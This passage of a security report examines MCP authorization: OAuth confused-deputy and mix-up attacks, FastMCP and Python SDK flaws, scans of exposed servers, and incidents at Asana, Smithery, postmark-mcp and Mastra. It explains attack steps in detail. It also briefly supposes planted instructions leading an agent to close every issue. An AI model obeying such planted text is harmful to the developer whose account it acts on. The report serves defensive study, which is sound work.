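5. IssueDesk sends an authorization code for the developer's account to the attacker's website, and the attacker exchanges it for an IssueDesk token.

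PKCE doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker's client started the request and has the right verifier. The audience check doesn't stop it because the token is for IssueDesk. The attacker never sees the developer's GitHub token, but IssueDesk uses it on the attacker's behalf, which makes IssueDesk the confused deputy.

The attack depends on IssueDesk not asking the developer to approve the new client. A server like this must therefore show its own approval page, once for each client, before it sends the browser to GitHub. The page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests at the outside service, and the address that will receive the code.

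An approval page is easy to get wrong. Kodem's *CVE-2026-27124* describes a flaw in FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers. A FastMCP server with GitHub sign-in asked for approval of a client but didn't properly check that the browser returning from GitHub was the one used to approve it. An attacker could approve a malicious client in their own browser, copy the resulting GitHub link, and persuade a victim to open it. If the victim was logged in to GitHub and had used the server before, the attacker got a code for the victim's account.

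vuln.today's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) gives a publication date of 31 March 2026 and a severity of 8.2, which counts as high. The flaw affects versions before 3.2.0. It was the framework's second problem of this kind in about five months. GitLab's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) covers one from October 2025, which concerned servers that use Microsoft's Entra ID for sign-in.

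To prevent the mistake in the GitHub case, the guidance requires the server to store a random value in the user's browser only after the user approves the client, and to check it when the browser returns. If the server stores the value earlier, an attacker can bypass the approval page.

### How a client identifies itself

The attacker in the example could register with IssueDesk because IssueDesk supported dynamic client registration, in which an unknown program registers itself automatically. MCP needed a method like this because any client may connect to any server, and their developers have usually never dealt with each other. But a program that registers this way can choose its own name, including "Visual Studio Code". *Client ID Metadata Documents Are the Future of MCP Client Registration* (2025), from Auth0, which sells sign-in services, adds that the method is complex and creates a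 lot of work for whoever runs the sign-in server.

The replacement is a client identity document. The client's developer publishes a short file online listing the client's name and the addresses where a sign-in server may send codes. The file's web address serves as the client ID. During sign-in, the sign-in server fetches the file and refuses any request whose return address isn't listed, as the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires. The name on the approval page is then tied to a website, and a company can accept only clients from certain domains.

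This works less well for programs on the user's own computer. They usually receive the code at a local address, and the document can't prove which program is listening there. Malicious software on the developer's machine could present the real Visual Studio Code document and collect the code. The developer would still see the correct name on the approval page. The specification advises sign-in servers to show an extra warning when a client lists only local addresses.

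The document also doesn't solve the confused deputy problem by itself. If IssueDesk accepts clients from any domain, an attacker can publish a document on their own domain and send the developer the same kind of link. IssueDesk still needs a separate approval for each client. Its sign-in server also faces the same risk as clients in step 1, because it now fetches web addresses supplied by strangers.

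### Asking for more scopes

The developer may at first want the agent only to read issues. IssueDesk can specify the scope for reading when it rejects the first request, and the missing scope when the agent later tries to close issue 14. The client then opens the browser so the developer can decide whether to grant the missing scope, and retries the call. It should stop after a few attempts.

Permissions stay small only if the server's developers work to limit them. If the server doesn't name any scopes when it first refuses a request, the client should request every scope in the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but the Model Context Protocol guidance describes publishing all possible scopes as a common mistake. The specification's reason for this fallback is that a general-purpose client lacks the information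 about each service to choose scopes, so the sign-in server and the user should decide. That is reasonable for the client, but the user sees the longest list at the start, when they know least about what the agent will need.

A server can also request scopes that it will probably need soon. This interrupts the user less often, but the agent may receive permissions that it never uses.

A narrow scope at IssueDesk doesn't limit IssueDesk's GitHub token. IssueDesk might let the developer's client only read issues, while IssueDesk's GitHub token has the much broader "repo" scope. IssueDesk's own code enforces the narrower limit. If that code has a fault, or somebody breaks into IssueDesk, the only remaining limit is the "repo" scope, which GitHub enforces. GitHub's approval page is therefore the more important of the two for the developer to read.

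### How the specification changed

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) notes that the 28 July 2026 version of MCP is the fifth. Each version after the first added to the authorization rules.

| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules on authorization |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for servers that clients reach over the web |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to one MCP server; each server has to list its sign-in servers |
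| November 2025 | Client identity documents recommended; dynamic client registration optional |
| July 2026 | Clients have to check the issuer and keep a separate registration for each sign-in server; dynamic client registration deprecated |

Before June 2025, a client that found no other information looked for the login page, the token address and the registration address at fixed locations. The June version of the MCP specification removed this fallback, according to Descope, a company that sells sign-in software. Clients now have to get the location of the sign-in server from the MCP server. This suits companies that already have a sign-in server for their other software, but it also lets a hostile MCP server control where the client goes next.

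WorkOS (2026), another seller of sign-in software, writes that many developers still skip two existing requirements: sending the server's address with the token request, mandatory since June 2025, and checking a token's audience when it arrives.

The November 2025 version also introduced Cross App Access, which Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes as moving authorization from the individual to the organisation. An employer could decide which applications may connect, a decision previously left to each employee.

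In July 2026, most of the attention went to the removal of sessions. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the issuer check and the separate registrations under "Minor changes". The registration rule prevents a client from using one sign-in server's credentials with another server. If IssueDesk switches to a new sign-in server, a client that registered with the old one has to register with the new one.

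Dynamic client registration will remain available until at least July 2027, because the maintainers' new policy guarantees at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. Until then, a client may fall back on it if the sign-in server doesn't support identity documents.

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, writes that the July version turned the lessons of audience confusion and confused deputies into "non-negotiable requirements". This is fair for many of the duties of clients and MCP servers, but much is still optional. Authorization itself is optional, so a remote server can comply with the protocol while letting anyone in without a token. Sign-in servers should, but don't have to, issue short-lived tokens, support client identity documents and include their issuer in the login response. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal for the issuer change,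 the maintainers didn't make it mandatory because not every sign-in server sends its issuer yet. They expect to require it in a later version. Even mandatory rules protect users only if servers follow them, and Zhou and colleagues set out to measure whether they do.

### The flaw in the official Python library

The issuer check addresses mix-up attacks, in which an attacker tries to make a client mistake a hostile sign-in server for an honest one and send the hostile server a code that the honest one issued. This is possible when a client uses several sign-in servers and the attacker controls one of them (Duende Software, 2026). Many traditional web applications use a single sign-in server, but an MCP client may use a different one for every server it connects to.

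In September 2026, the maintainers of MCP's official Python library disclosed that a hostile MCP server could direct the library's client to send sign-in secrets to an address the server's operator controlled. A security tester had published the weakness earlier that year under the name Elliot Belt.

*MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* (Belt, 2026) describes how an attack would work. The user connects to a hostile MCP server, which gives the attacker's machine as its sign-in server. The client fetches a description from that machine that lists the genuine login page of a provider such as Google or GitHub, but a token address that belongs to the attacker. The user sees the real login page and has no reason to be suspicious. After the login, the client sends the authorization code and the PKCE verifier to the attacker's address. The attacker can then exchange both at the real provider for a token to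 the user's account.

PKCE protects an authorization code that someone intercepts in transit, but it fails here because the client itself sends both the code and the verifier to the wrong place.

Belt tested this with a hostile server and a small client built on the library's own functions for reading sign-in descriptions. The client sent the code, the verifier and its client secret to the hostile server. The hostile server also supplied the login page, so the test shows that the library didn't check where it was sending secrets, but not that Belt could take over an account at Google or GitHub. To do that, an attacker would also need a client ID that the real provider accepts. According to Belt, Anthropic confirmed that the attack was viable. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate because a public proposal to make issuer checks mandatory already covered the problem.

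Two checks on the issuer were missing. The first concerns the sign-in server's description. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the issuer in that description to be identical to the address that the client used to look it up, and an older OAuth standard already required the same. The other check is the one in step 5, where the client compares the issuer in the login response with the one it recorded. Which of them catches an attack depends on what the attacker writes in the description:

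| Issuer in the hostile description | Check on the description | Check on the login response |
|---|---|---|
| The honest provider's address | Fails, so the client stops | Would pass |
| The attacker's own address | Passes | Fails, if the honest provider includes its issuer |

The hostile server in Belt's test gave its own address, so checking the description alone would not have stopped it. But without that check, an attacker could copy the honest provider's issuer, and the comparison in step 5 would pass. A client therefore needs both checks, but if the honest provider doesn't include its issuer in the response, the client has nothing to compare and continues with the sign-in.

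Belt also proposes that clients reject any description whose addresses aren't all on the issuer's own domain. This would stop both versions of the attack without depending on the provider, but it would break sign-in with honest providers that spread their addresses over several domains, as Google does.

Whether a program has the check on the login response depends on its version of the library. Zuplo, a company that sells software for managing web interfaces, compared MCP clients at the end of July 2026. Its *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* (2026) reports that this version, from the older 1.x line, did no issuer validation. Version 2.0.0 was the only client in the comparison that did, according to Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* (2026). Developers on 1.29.0 therefore had to move to the new line to get the check. Their users had little way of knowing it was missing, because a host application doesn't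 normally show which library it uses and the login page looks normal in this attack.

An attacker still has to get the user to connect to a hostile server and log in. That is a real obstacle if the user connects only to servers from companies they know, but a small one if they try new servers from public lists.

### What a correctly issued token still allows

Even if every check works, OAuth shows only that the developer gave this client access, not that the developer wanted a particular call. If planted instructions lead the agent to close every issue in the project, IssueDesk still receives a token with the right audience and scope.

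Adding scopes in steps gives the developer one chance to notice the planted instructions. If the agent has permission only to read, the instructions cause an approval page to appear during a task that shouldn't change anything. But a developer who has already let the agent close issues, perhaps for an earlier task, won't see that page.

Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* considers the July 2026 changes to OAuth worth adopting, but says they improve only how a client authenticates to a server. Whoever runs the system is still responsible for deciding whether to allow each request and for recording what the agent did. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, from the access-control company Permit.io, makes the same distinction between delegating access to an account and deciding whether a particular tool call should run. Both companies sell security software, and Permit.io's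 products make this kind of tool-call decision.

A company can do part of this without buying anything. If it registers IssueDesk as a GitHub App instead of an OAuth app, it can request permission for issues alone. GitHub would then refuse any change to the code, although a deceived agent could still close every issue in the repositories the developer has selected.

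## What studies of live remote servers found

Researchers first measured MCP through its directories. In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 17,630 listings from six directories and kept 8,401 as valid projects. The rest, more than half, were placeholders, copies or abandoned work. But a listing doesn't show whether a server is running or whether callers have to sign in, so someone has to contact the server to find out.

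Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University, looked for live remote MCP servers for a study published in May 2026. They searched for text typical of MCP on Shodan and FOFA, two search engines that index internet-connected machines instead of web pages, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. Their program sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that responded as an MCP server should. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found only one that wasn't an MCP server.

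| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth sign-in | 2,428 | 30.45% |

These are shares of addresses, and one server can have several. When the researchers later examined 1,118 of the OAuth addresses more closely, they removed 387 as duplicates. The shares of servers would be different if duplicates are more common in one group than in the others.

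### What the open servers gave access to

An open server isn't always a mistake, since one that reports the weather doesn't need authentication. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was connected to a company's customer database. The company had meant the server for internal use but hadn't set up authentication, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the problem to the company. They don't say how many servers they examined, so their finding doesn't show how common such exposures are.

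Wiz, which sells cloud security software, reports in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* that about 70% of exposed servers listed all their tools for an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data when called, and about 10% gave access to a sensitive system. One server returned a named person's retirement account balance. Wiz doesn't give the number of servers behind these percentages, but the drop from 70% to 10% is a good reason not to call it a data breach whenever a server lists its tools.

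Some servers are open because of their default settings. The program mcp-router puts several MCP servers behind one address. According to *CVE-2026-81094* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, mcp-router accepted connections from other machines by default and required a token only if the operator asked for one. Without a token, anyone who could reach it could use every server behind it. The corrected version will not start without a token unless it accepts connections only from its own machine.

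The MCP server for Telnyx, a communications service, also accepted callers without a credential. It forwarded their requests with its own stored API key, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81098* (2026) describes. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore use it as a confused deputy, without stealing the key or deceiving a model.

A server may also ask for approval once and then stop checking who is calling. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of 6,137 MCP servers. Of these, 2,846 (46.4%) either lacked authorization or reused an earlier approval for later calls, regardless of the caller. If one employee connects such a server to a GitHub account, a colleague who never signed in may be able to use the account too. The risk depends on where the server runs, which its code doesn't show. A server on a single-user laptop with no outside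 connections may have no other callers.

### Nine flaws in the sign-in process

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether OAuth servers carried out the sign-in safely. They connected to each server from Visual Studio Code, recorded complete sign-ins, and altered individual requests to see which the server would still accept. They checked all 379 of their program's alerts by hand and confirmed 325. All 119 servers they could test had at least one flaw.

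The study sorts the flaws into four classes. In the table, the return address is where the sign-in server sends the authorization code.

| Class | What the server did wrong | Servers, out of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic client registration (115 servers) | Let an anonymous client register any return address | 114 |
| | Accepted a client ID that nobody had registered | 12 |
| Delegated authorization, where the MCP server itself signs in to an outside service (18 servers) | Used PKCE with the client but not with the outside service | 12 |
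| | Put a return address into data that passes through the browser, without checking whether anyone had changed it | 7 |
| Open client environments, where the client can't keep a long-term secret (102 servers) | Let the client leave out PKCE or use a weak form of it | 81 |
| | Didn't show the return address on the approval page | 72 |
| Common OAuth mistakes (34 servers) | Accepted a return address other than the registered one | 28 |
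| | Let the same authorization code work more than once | 6 |
| | Used a missing or predictable value to match the login response to the request | 3 |

The nine counts add up to 335, ten more than the study's total, but the difference is too small to change the ranking of the flaws.

The most common flaw affected a server that gives coding agents access to an application's error reports. The server did not check the return address when a client registered, so an attacker could register a client with their own website as the return address, send a user the sign-in link and use the resulting code to take over the user's session. The confused deputy attack on IssueDesk worked similarly but relied on an earlier approval, whereas this one requires the user to approve a client they never asked for.

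In a second case, the server let agents create, edit and delete documents in a workspace. Its sign-in server didn't compare the return address in a request with the registered one, so an attacker could use a legitimate client's ID and have the authorization code sent to their own website. It also allowed sign-ins without PKCE. Zhou and colleagues attribute the takeover to the combination, because without PKCE the attacker needs no verifier to use the code. But the unchecked return address was the important flaw. Here too, the attacker starts the sign-in and can supply a matching challenge and verifier, so requiring PKCE would probably not have stopped the attack.

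### Which flaws let an attacker take over an account

The researchers stopped once they had confirmed a flaw and tried complete takeovers only in controlled environments, so not all 325 flaws were shown to allow a takeover. The nine types of flaw also differ a good deal in what they let an attacker do.

Three of the flaws can send a code straight to an attacker if a user clicks a link and approves: accepting any return address at registration, accepting a changed one during sign-in, and accepting a changed one in the data that passes through the browser. Of the 28 servers that accepted a changed return address, 15 accepted an entirely different domain. The other 13 accepted only smaller changes, such as a page that doesn't exist on the registered site.

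Reusable authorization codes and missing PKCE help only an attacker who has already obtained a code. Missing PKCE between the MCP server and the outside service is usually even less serious, because a server, unlike a program on a user's laptop, can keep a secret that proves its identity.

Sources differ on how serious the most common flaw is. It accounts for seven of the nine entries that the study added to CVE, the public list of software flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-79786* (2026) describes the same missing check in the monitoring program Coroot and rates it high, at 7.0 out of 10. Corgea's *n8n has Open Redirect in MCP OAuth Consent Flow* gives a medium rating of 4.7 for the automation program n8n, but the only harm it describes is that a user who clicks "Deny" lands on the attacker's website. Tenable's *OAuth Dynamic Client Registration Permissive Redirect URI*, which describes an automated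 test, rates unrestricted return addresses as low severity.

The difficulty arises partly because clients that register themselves supply their own return addresses. The problem is older than MCP. In *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, a December 2025 IETF discussion among the engineers who maintain OAuth, one participant pointed out that their security guidance already describes attackers who register a client correctly and then use it for phishing.

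The harm therefore depends heavily on what the user can see before approving. Of the 119 servers, 114 accepted any return address and 72 didn't show it on the approval page. At least 67 must have done both:

114 + 72 − 119 = 67

On more than half of the tested servers, even a user who reads the whole approval page can't tell that the code will go to a stranger's website. This is a stronger result than the finding that every server had some flaw.

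### How far the 119 servers represent the rest

The 119 servers are 4.9% of the 2,428 with OAuth. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that advertised dynamic client registration, because they would have had to register with the others by hand. This left 1,118 servers, and most of these dropped out too:

| Reason for leaving a server out | Servers |
|---|---|
| Duplicate of another server | 387 |
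| Access restricted by a company | 316 |
| Connection or test failed | 207 |
| Registration advertised but not available | 50 |
| No authentication required after all | 32 |
| Sign-in finished without any action by the user | 7 |

A server that doesn't let clients register themselves can't have this flaw, so the figure of 114 out of 119 applies to servers with open registration, not to OAuth servers in general. Even if all 1,118 servers with open registration had the flaw, they would make up only 46% of those with OAuth.

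The other shares may not apply to untested servers either. Security staff may look after the 316 servers with company restrictions, though nobody tested whether sign-in on those servers was any better. But strangers can join the tested servers, which makes them the easiest for an attacker to try. The study also came out before the July 2026 version of MCP deprecated dynamic registration, so later servers may do better on the most common flaw.

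### Why another study found far fewer servers with OAuth

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) reports that 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Padilla, an independent security researcher, scanned for servers four times in July 2026, confirmed 640, and audited the 414 that responded well enough to test.

The gap between the two studies is partly due to different definitions. In Zhou and colleagues' study, 69.55% of servers also lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed key. Padilla sometimes calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated", which overstates the finding. The one scan that counted servers whose tools anyone could use without a credential found 106 out of 464, or 23%, a smaller share than the 40.55% in the earlier study.

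Much of the remaining difference comes from how the studies selected servers. Padilla drew addresses from eleven sources, including code-sharing sites, MCP directories and the public records of website certificates. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it completed the opening exchange, and did not test servers that answered with an authentication error. But a server that follows the MCP authorization rules refuses a request without a token, as IssueDesk did in the first step of its sign-in, so many servers with working OAuth would not have been tested. Zhou and colleagues included such servers in their count.

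A third sample had a smaller share of open servers. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) took 179 addresses from the official MCP registry and from Smithery, a directory that also hosts servers. Of the 76 servers Sohail could reach, 63 required authentication, 7 were open and 6 failed to connect properly. The difference was mostly due to the hosting company. Smithery puts its own sign-in in front of the servers it hosts, and none of the 56 in the sample was open. Of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, 7 (35%) were open. That share is close to the Fudan-led study's figure, but 20 servers are too few to confirm it.

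The search engines used in that study may also have missed many servers like Smithery's. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Shodan and FOFA may not find servers behind content delivery networks, which relay traffic between a website and its visitors. In Sohail's sample, 65 of the 76 servers were on the network of Cloudflare, a large content delivery company. The share of all remote servers that are open may therefore be well below 40%, depending on how many run on platforms that require a sign-in. Sohail's figures may also be out of date, because the paper appeared in September 2026 but its stated measurement date is June 2025.

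### Servers that run commands for strangers

On the confirmed servers, Padilla found 687 tools that required no credential and appeared to run commands on the server's machine. These are more serious than an open tool that reads one database, because someone who can run any command may also be able to read the server's environment variables, where many servers keep their keys.

The count is limited because Padilla identified the tools largely by their names and descriptions and sent only harmless test commands. It is also a count of tools, and one server can offer several. The scan of 21 July is a better guide to the number of servers. In that scan, 41 of 464 servers received Padilla's highest risk rating, and the study describes this group as running commands without authentication.

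Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, reports in *MCP Servers on the Internet* that it found 12,520 open MCP services in April 2026 and classed 687 of them as offering control of a system. Padilla also gives the number 687, but for something else. Padilla cites Censys for a different figure, and the match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to wait for someone to repeat the count. Only about 90 of the services in the Censys scan had a tool with an unmistakable name such as "run_command". Censys didn't run any of the tools and warns that many of the servers may be tests or decoys. One had "prod-corp" in its name and offered what looked like a company's API keys, but Censys thinks it was probably a trap for attackers.

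Padilla's study also reports 68 hand-checked vulnerabilities, which deserve more weight than its automated counts, such as the 38 servers listed under command injection. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that existing security scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts the researchers sampled were correct.

Manual checks can also be inconclusive. Padilla concluded that one server could reach the internal address where Amazon's cloud issues credentials, because the server took 11.9 seconds to reply instead of 0.3. The delay could also mean that the connection failed. Wiz has firmer evidence of the same weakness, because it received temporary cloud credentials from a small number of hosts.

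Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. This suggests that a large share were experiments or temporary copies, which are less likely to be connected to customers' accounts. Servers with the highest risk rating disappeared less often (9 of 41).

### Token scopes and linked accounts

None of these studies measured what the credentials behind the servers permit. *MCP Security*, from Trend Micro's TrendAI brand, comes closest for servers without authentication. It found 492 of them, which offered 1,402 tools in total. At least eight had tools to create and delete cloud resources directly. But a server's list of tools doesn't show what its stored credential permits.

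For servers with OAuth, the missing information is the scope of the token for the outside service. Of the 119 tested servers, 81 connected to such a service. Hush Security could classify the scope of many keys because it found them in public files, but a scan from outside can't reveal a token stored on a server. Researchers could still learn part of the answer without accessing anyone else's data. They could sign in to each server with their own test account and record the permissions it requests, which the outside service's approval page normally lists.

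The number of real accounts is harder to determine. These studies count a server with one test user the same as a server that stores tokens for ten thousand customers. Zhou and colleagues used only their own accounts and didn't use tokens to read other people's data. That was the right choice, but it meant they couldn't count the accounts at risk. The services that issue the tokens could count them more easily, because users approve each application on those services' pages.

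## Failures on the server's side at Asana, Smithery and postmark-mcp

Secure sign-in protects an account only if the server handles the user's data and keys properly. In three cases from 2025, whoever wrote or ran the server was at fault, not the users or their agents. Asana, which makes work-planning software, ran an MCP server that could show one customer's data to another. A flaw at Smithery, the directory that also hosts servers, let researchers take control of thousands of them. The author of postmark-mcp, a package for sending email, changed it to secretly send copies of emails to an outside address.

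### Asana and the separation between customers

Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025. Customers had to opt in, and Asana's *MCP Server* documentation warned that the experimental beta might produce errors. On 4 June, Asana discovered that the server could expose other organisations' data to a user. These data could include projects, teams and tasks, according to Asana's notice to customers, quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025). TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* also lists discussions and uploaded files. The fault was apparently present from the first release, almost five weeks before Asana discovered it.

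TechRadar reports that Asana said about 1,000 customers were affected, although an Asana spokesperson declined to give The Register a number (Lyons). Each customer is an organisation, which may have many users. Asana notified every organisation where somebody had used the server, so the figure is probably the number of organisations that used it, not the number whose data was shown to outsiders.

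Asana said the fault did not result from a hack, and UpGuard reports no sign that anyone viewed another organisation's data. Nine months later, Asana's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, still described the exposure as potential.

Asana took the server offline soon after finding the fault and brought it back on 17 June. It did not tell customers about the fault until 16 June, twelve days after finding it. Until then, its status page described the outage as maintenance, according to the copy in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), and people who had received another organisation's data had no reason to look for it or delete it. Asana's notice asked customers to find and delete any such data, and offered each customer logs of its own users' activity on the server. Asana also reset all connections so that each organisation could decide whether to reconnect, according to SANS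 NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025).

A correctly scoped token doesn't prevent this kind of leak. The scope may permit reading tasks, but when many organisations share a service, separate code must limit each user to their own organisation's tasks.

Suppose an employee of company A asks an agent for overdue tasks, using a token that permits only reading tasks. The server confirms that the token is genuine and covers the request, then searches for overdue tasks. If the search isn't limited to company A, or if the server reuses an answer stored for company B, the employee receives B's tasks. In either case, the token check worked correctly, since the employee was allowed to read tasks. Both faults are hypothetical because, according to Lyons, Asana's public report did not explain the coding error.

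Company B could not have prevented this by choosing its own tokens more carefully, because the request used A's token. B would not have seen an approval prompt either. Only leaving the feature off might have protected B, since Asana's choice of whom to notify suggests that organisations without MCP users were not at risk.

A's token may still have limited the kinds of data that leaked. UpGuard writes that the exposure stayed within the MCP user's permissions. Users had no permission to see other organisations' data, so UpGuard probably means that someone who could read only tasks would have received only tasks.

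The Asana case is an exception to the rule that a token's limits are the most dependable restriction on what a tool can reach. That rule assumes the service enforces the limits correctly, and Asana had written the faulty MCP server itself. If another company runs the MCP server, the service can act as a second check. When the server fetches tasks with the second token it holds for each user, it can't use company A's token to fetch company B's tasks, as long as the service separates its customers properly. The server could still give A an answer it had stored for B.

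Asana has since built a newer server. According to Asana's developer guide, the company planned to shut down the beta's address in May 2026, and administrators can allow or block each AI application that connects to the newer server. This control would not have prevented the beta's failure, because an approved application would have received the wrong data just as easily.

### Smithery and thousands of servers behind one token

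Smithery built its hosted servers from code in developers' GitHub repositories. A settings file in each project specified which folder to use for the build, but Smithery did not check that the folder was inside the project. Researchers at GitGuardian submitted a server whose settings specified a folder outside their project, and obtained files from the machine where Smithery built other developers' servers.

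One file contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran the servers. Smithery used it to store finished servers in Fly.io's registry, but the token also let its holder run commands on the machines. GitGuardian explains that Fly.io uses a single type of token for both purposes, so whether a token can do both depends on the permissions of the account behind it. Like the PocketOS token, this one permitted much more than its task required.

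The token covered 3,243 apps. Most were hosted MCP servers, and some belonged to Smithery's own infrastructure. The researchers ran a harmless command on one of the servers and found that they had administrator access. They then recorded the network traffic arriving at a server and found a Brave Search API key in a client's request. They don't say whose key it was.

GitGuardian's researchers had access to thousands of servers and demonstrated the capture of one key. GitGuardian writes that the same method would have worked on the other servers and could have exposed thousands of customers' keys for hundreds of services, which is a plausible estimate of what a thief could have taken. Its summary goes further than the evidence when it says the flaw "compromised thousands of AI servers and their associated credentials".

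The number of apps is also a poor measure of how many keys were at risk, because an unused server receives no keys and a popular one may receive thousands. Clients sent their keys with their requests, so an attacker who recorded traffic would have captured only the keys of people who used a server during the recording. The number of captured keys would have grown the longer the attack went unnoticed.

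GitGuardian discovered the flaw on 10 June 2025 and reported it on 13 June, once it had a complete demonstration. Smithery replaced the Fly.io token the next day and finished the repair on 15 June. SC Media and GitGuardian both report no indication that criminals used the flaw. GitGuardian doesn't explain who looked for signs of misuse or how far back the records went, so these reports are weaker evidence than a published search of Smithery's logs would be.

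Replacing the Fly.io token would have shut out anyone who had copied it, but would not have disabled any API keys they had already recorded. Most of the hosted servers used long-lived keys, according to GitGuardian, so a stolen key might have worked for months.

Users of a hosted server have to trust both its developer and the hosting company, which may be different parties. In a separate article on secrets in MCP, GitGuardian notes that users' credentials reach both. A developer can write a good server and still expose its users' keys by choosing a careless host.

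Whether hosting many servers in one place increases the total risk is less clear. Suppose there are 3,000 servers, and each has a 1% chance of a break-in during a year. If different companies run them and the break-ins are independent, about 30 servers suffer one in an average year. If one company runs them all and a break-in there exposes every server, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance of losing all 3,000. The average is 30 servers in both cases:

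3,000 × 0.01 = 30

These figures are invented, and in practice the 1% would not stay the same. A break-in becomes more likely when a host holds thousands of customers' keys, because attackers will put far more effort into it. But such a host can also afford better security than a hobbyist with one server, and in Sohail's sample none of the servers that Smithery hosted was open to strangers. Central hosting also made the repair fast. Smithery fixed its platform two days after the report, and users didn't have to install anything, whereas the fix for Anthropic's Postgres server was slow to reach users.

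The worst case is still much worse, and GitGuardian cites a similar attack in 2025. Attackers stole OAuth credentials that the sales software company Salesloft stored for its customers, and used them to get into the customers' systems. So moving from pasted API keys to OAuth can reduce the danger of storing many users' tokens together, but doesn't remove it.

### postmark-mcp and the hidden copy

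Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their programs. In September 2025, the security company Koi found that postmark-mcp, an MCP server for Postmark, was secretly copying outgoing messages to an address on a domain that Koi linked to the package's author. The server was available on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Its early versions sent email as promised, but in version 1.0.16 the author added one line of code that put an extra recipient in the BCC field, which other recipients can't see.

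Suppose a user asks an agent to send a price offer to a customer. The host shows the user the tool call with the correct address, subject and text, and the user approves it. The server then adds the extra recipient and passes the message to Postmark, which checks the token and delivers the email to both addresses. The server's reply to the agent confirms that the message was sent and lists only the customer's address.

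Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, which shows that the tool had no input for a BCC address and did not mention one in its reply. A scanner that checked only the tool's inputs and description would have found nothing suspicious. Better training would not have helped the model refuse, because the model never received the address.

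The token could not stop the copy either, because adding a recipient is an ordinary part of sending email. Even a token that permitted only sending would have allowed it. The server added the recipient after the host's approval prompt and before Postmark's check, so Postmark received a valid request from an authorised program. Blocking the copy would have required restricting who could receive the email, as well as what the tool could do.

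Restricting the server's network connections would also have failed to stop the copies, because the server contacted only Postmark to send the message, and Postmark delivered the copy. Snyk advises companies to block the author's domain on their networks until they have investigated. That might stop other traffic to that domain, but not these copies, because they left from Postmark's machines.

Snyk dates the first version of postmark-mcp to 15 September 2025, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. The developer therefore released all the harmless versions in about two days, too little time to earn much of a reputation. Some accounts exaggerate how long people had trusted the package. Koi, for example, writes that a tool like this can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious.

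The package's name probably did more to win trust. Postmark said that the package was an impersonation and that the company had not published its own MCP server on npm. Koi found that the author had copied the code from Postmark's official GitHub repository and added the malicious line. Someone who checked Postmark's documentation instead of searching npm for the name could have avoided the package even before the author changed the code.

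Nobody has published a reliable count of the stolen emails. Koi starts from 1,500 downloads a week, guesses that 20% led to active use, and treats each of those as an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day:

- 1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations
- 300 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day at the low end
- 300 × 50 = 15,000 emails a day at the high end

Koi calls this a guess, and it is probably too high. ThaiCERT counts about 1,643 downloads in total, which may include the harmless versions, automated downloads and people who downloaded several versions. In the code that Snyk published, a second tool, which sends messages based on templates, doesn't have the BCC line. Companies often use templates for routine messages such as invoices and password resets, so Koi's phrase "every email" is too broad. None of these accounts names a victim, but the code clearly shows what the tool with the BCC line did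 when someone used it.

According to Koi, the author had deleted the package from npm by 25 September. This prevented new installations, but copies already on people's computers would continue to send email to the extra address until someone removed them.

### A genuine project's updates in 2026

In June 2026, attackers compromised a real project instead of imitating one. They took over an account that could publish packages for Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, and released new versions of more than 140 packages on npm (Microsoft, 2026). Each new version required an additional package, easy-day-js, whose name resembled that of dayjs, a date library with more than 57 million downloads a week.

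The updates required version 1.11.21 of easy-day-js or a compatible newer one, so developers' machines installed 1.11.22, which contained the malicious code. The code ran during installation and contacted a server the attackers controlled. The attackers had also marked their Mastra versions as the latest, so anyone who installed a Mastra package without specifying a version got a malicious one.

Microsoft's account of the Mastra attack explains how it spread in more detail than any published account of postmark-mcp does, although the target was a framework and not MCP servers in particular. A developer who had correctly confirmed that the Mastra packages were official would still have been at risk. Pinning the exact version of each package and its dependencies would have kept existing projects on the old code until the developer chose to update. But pinning also delays security fixes, so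 someone has to review new versions regularly.

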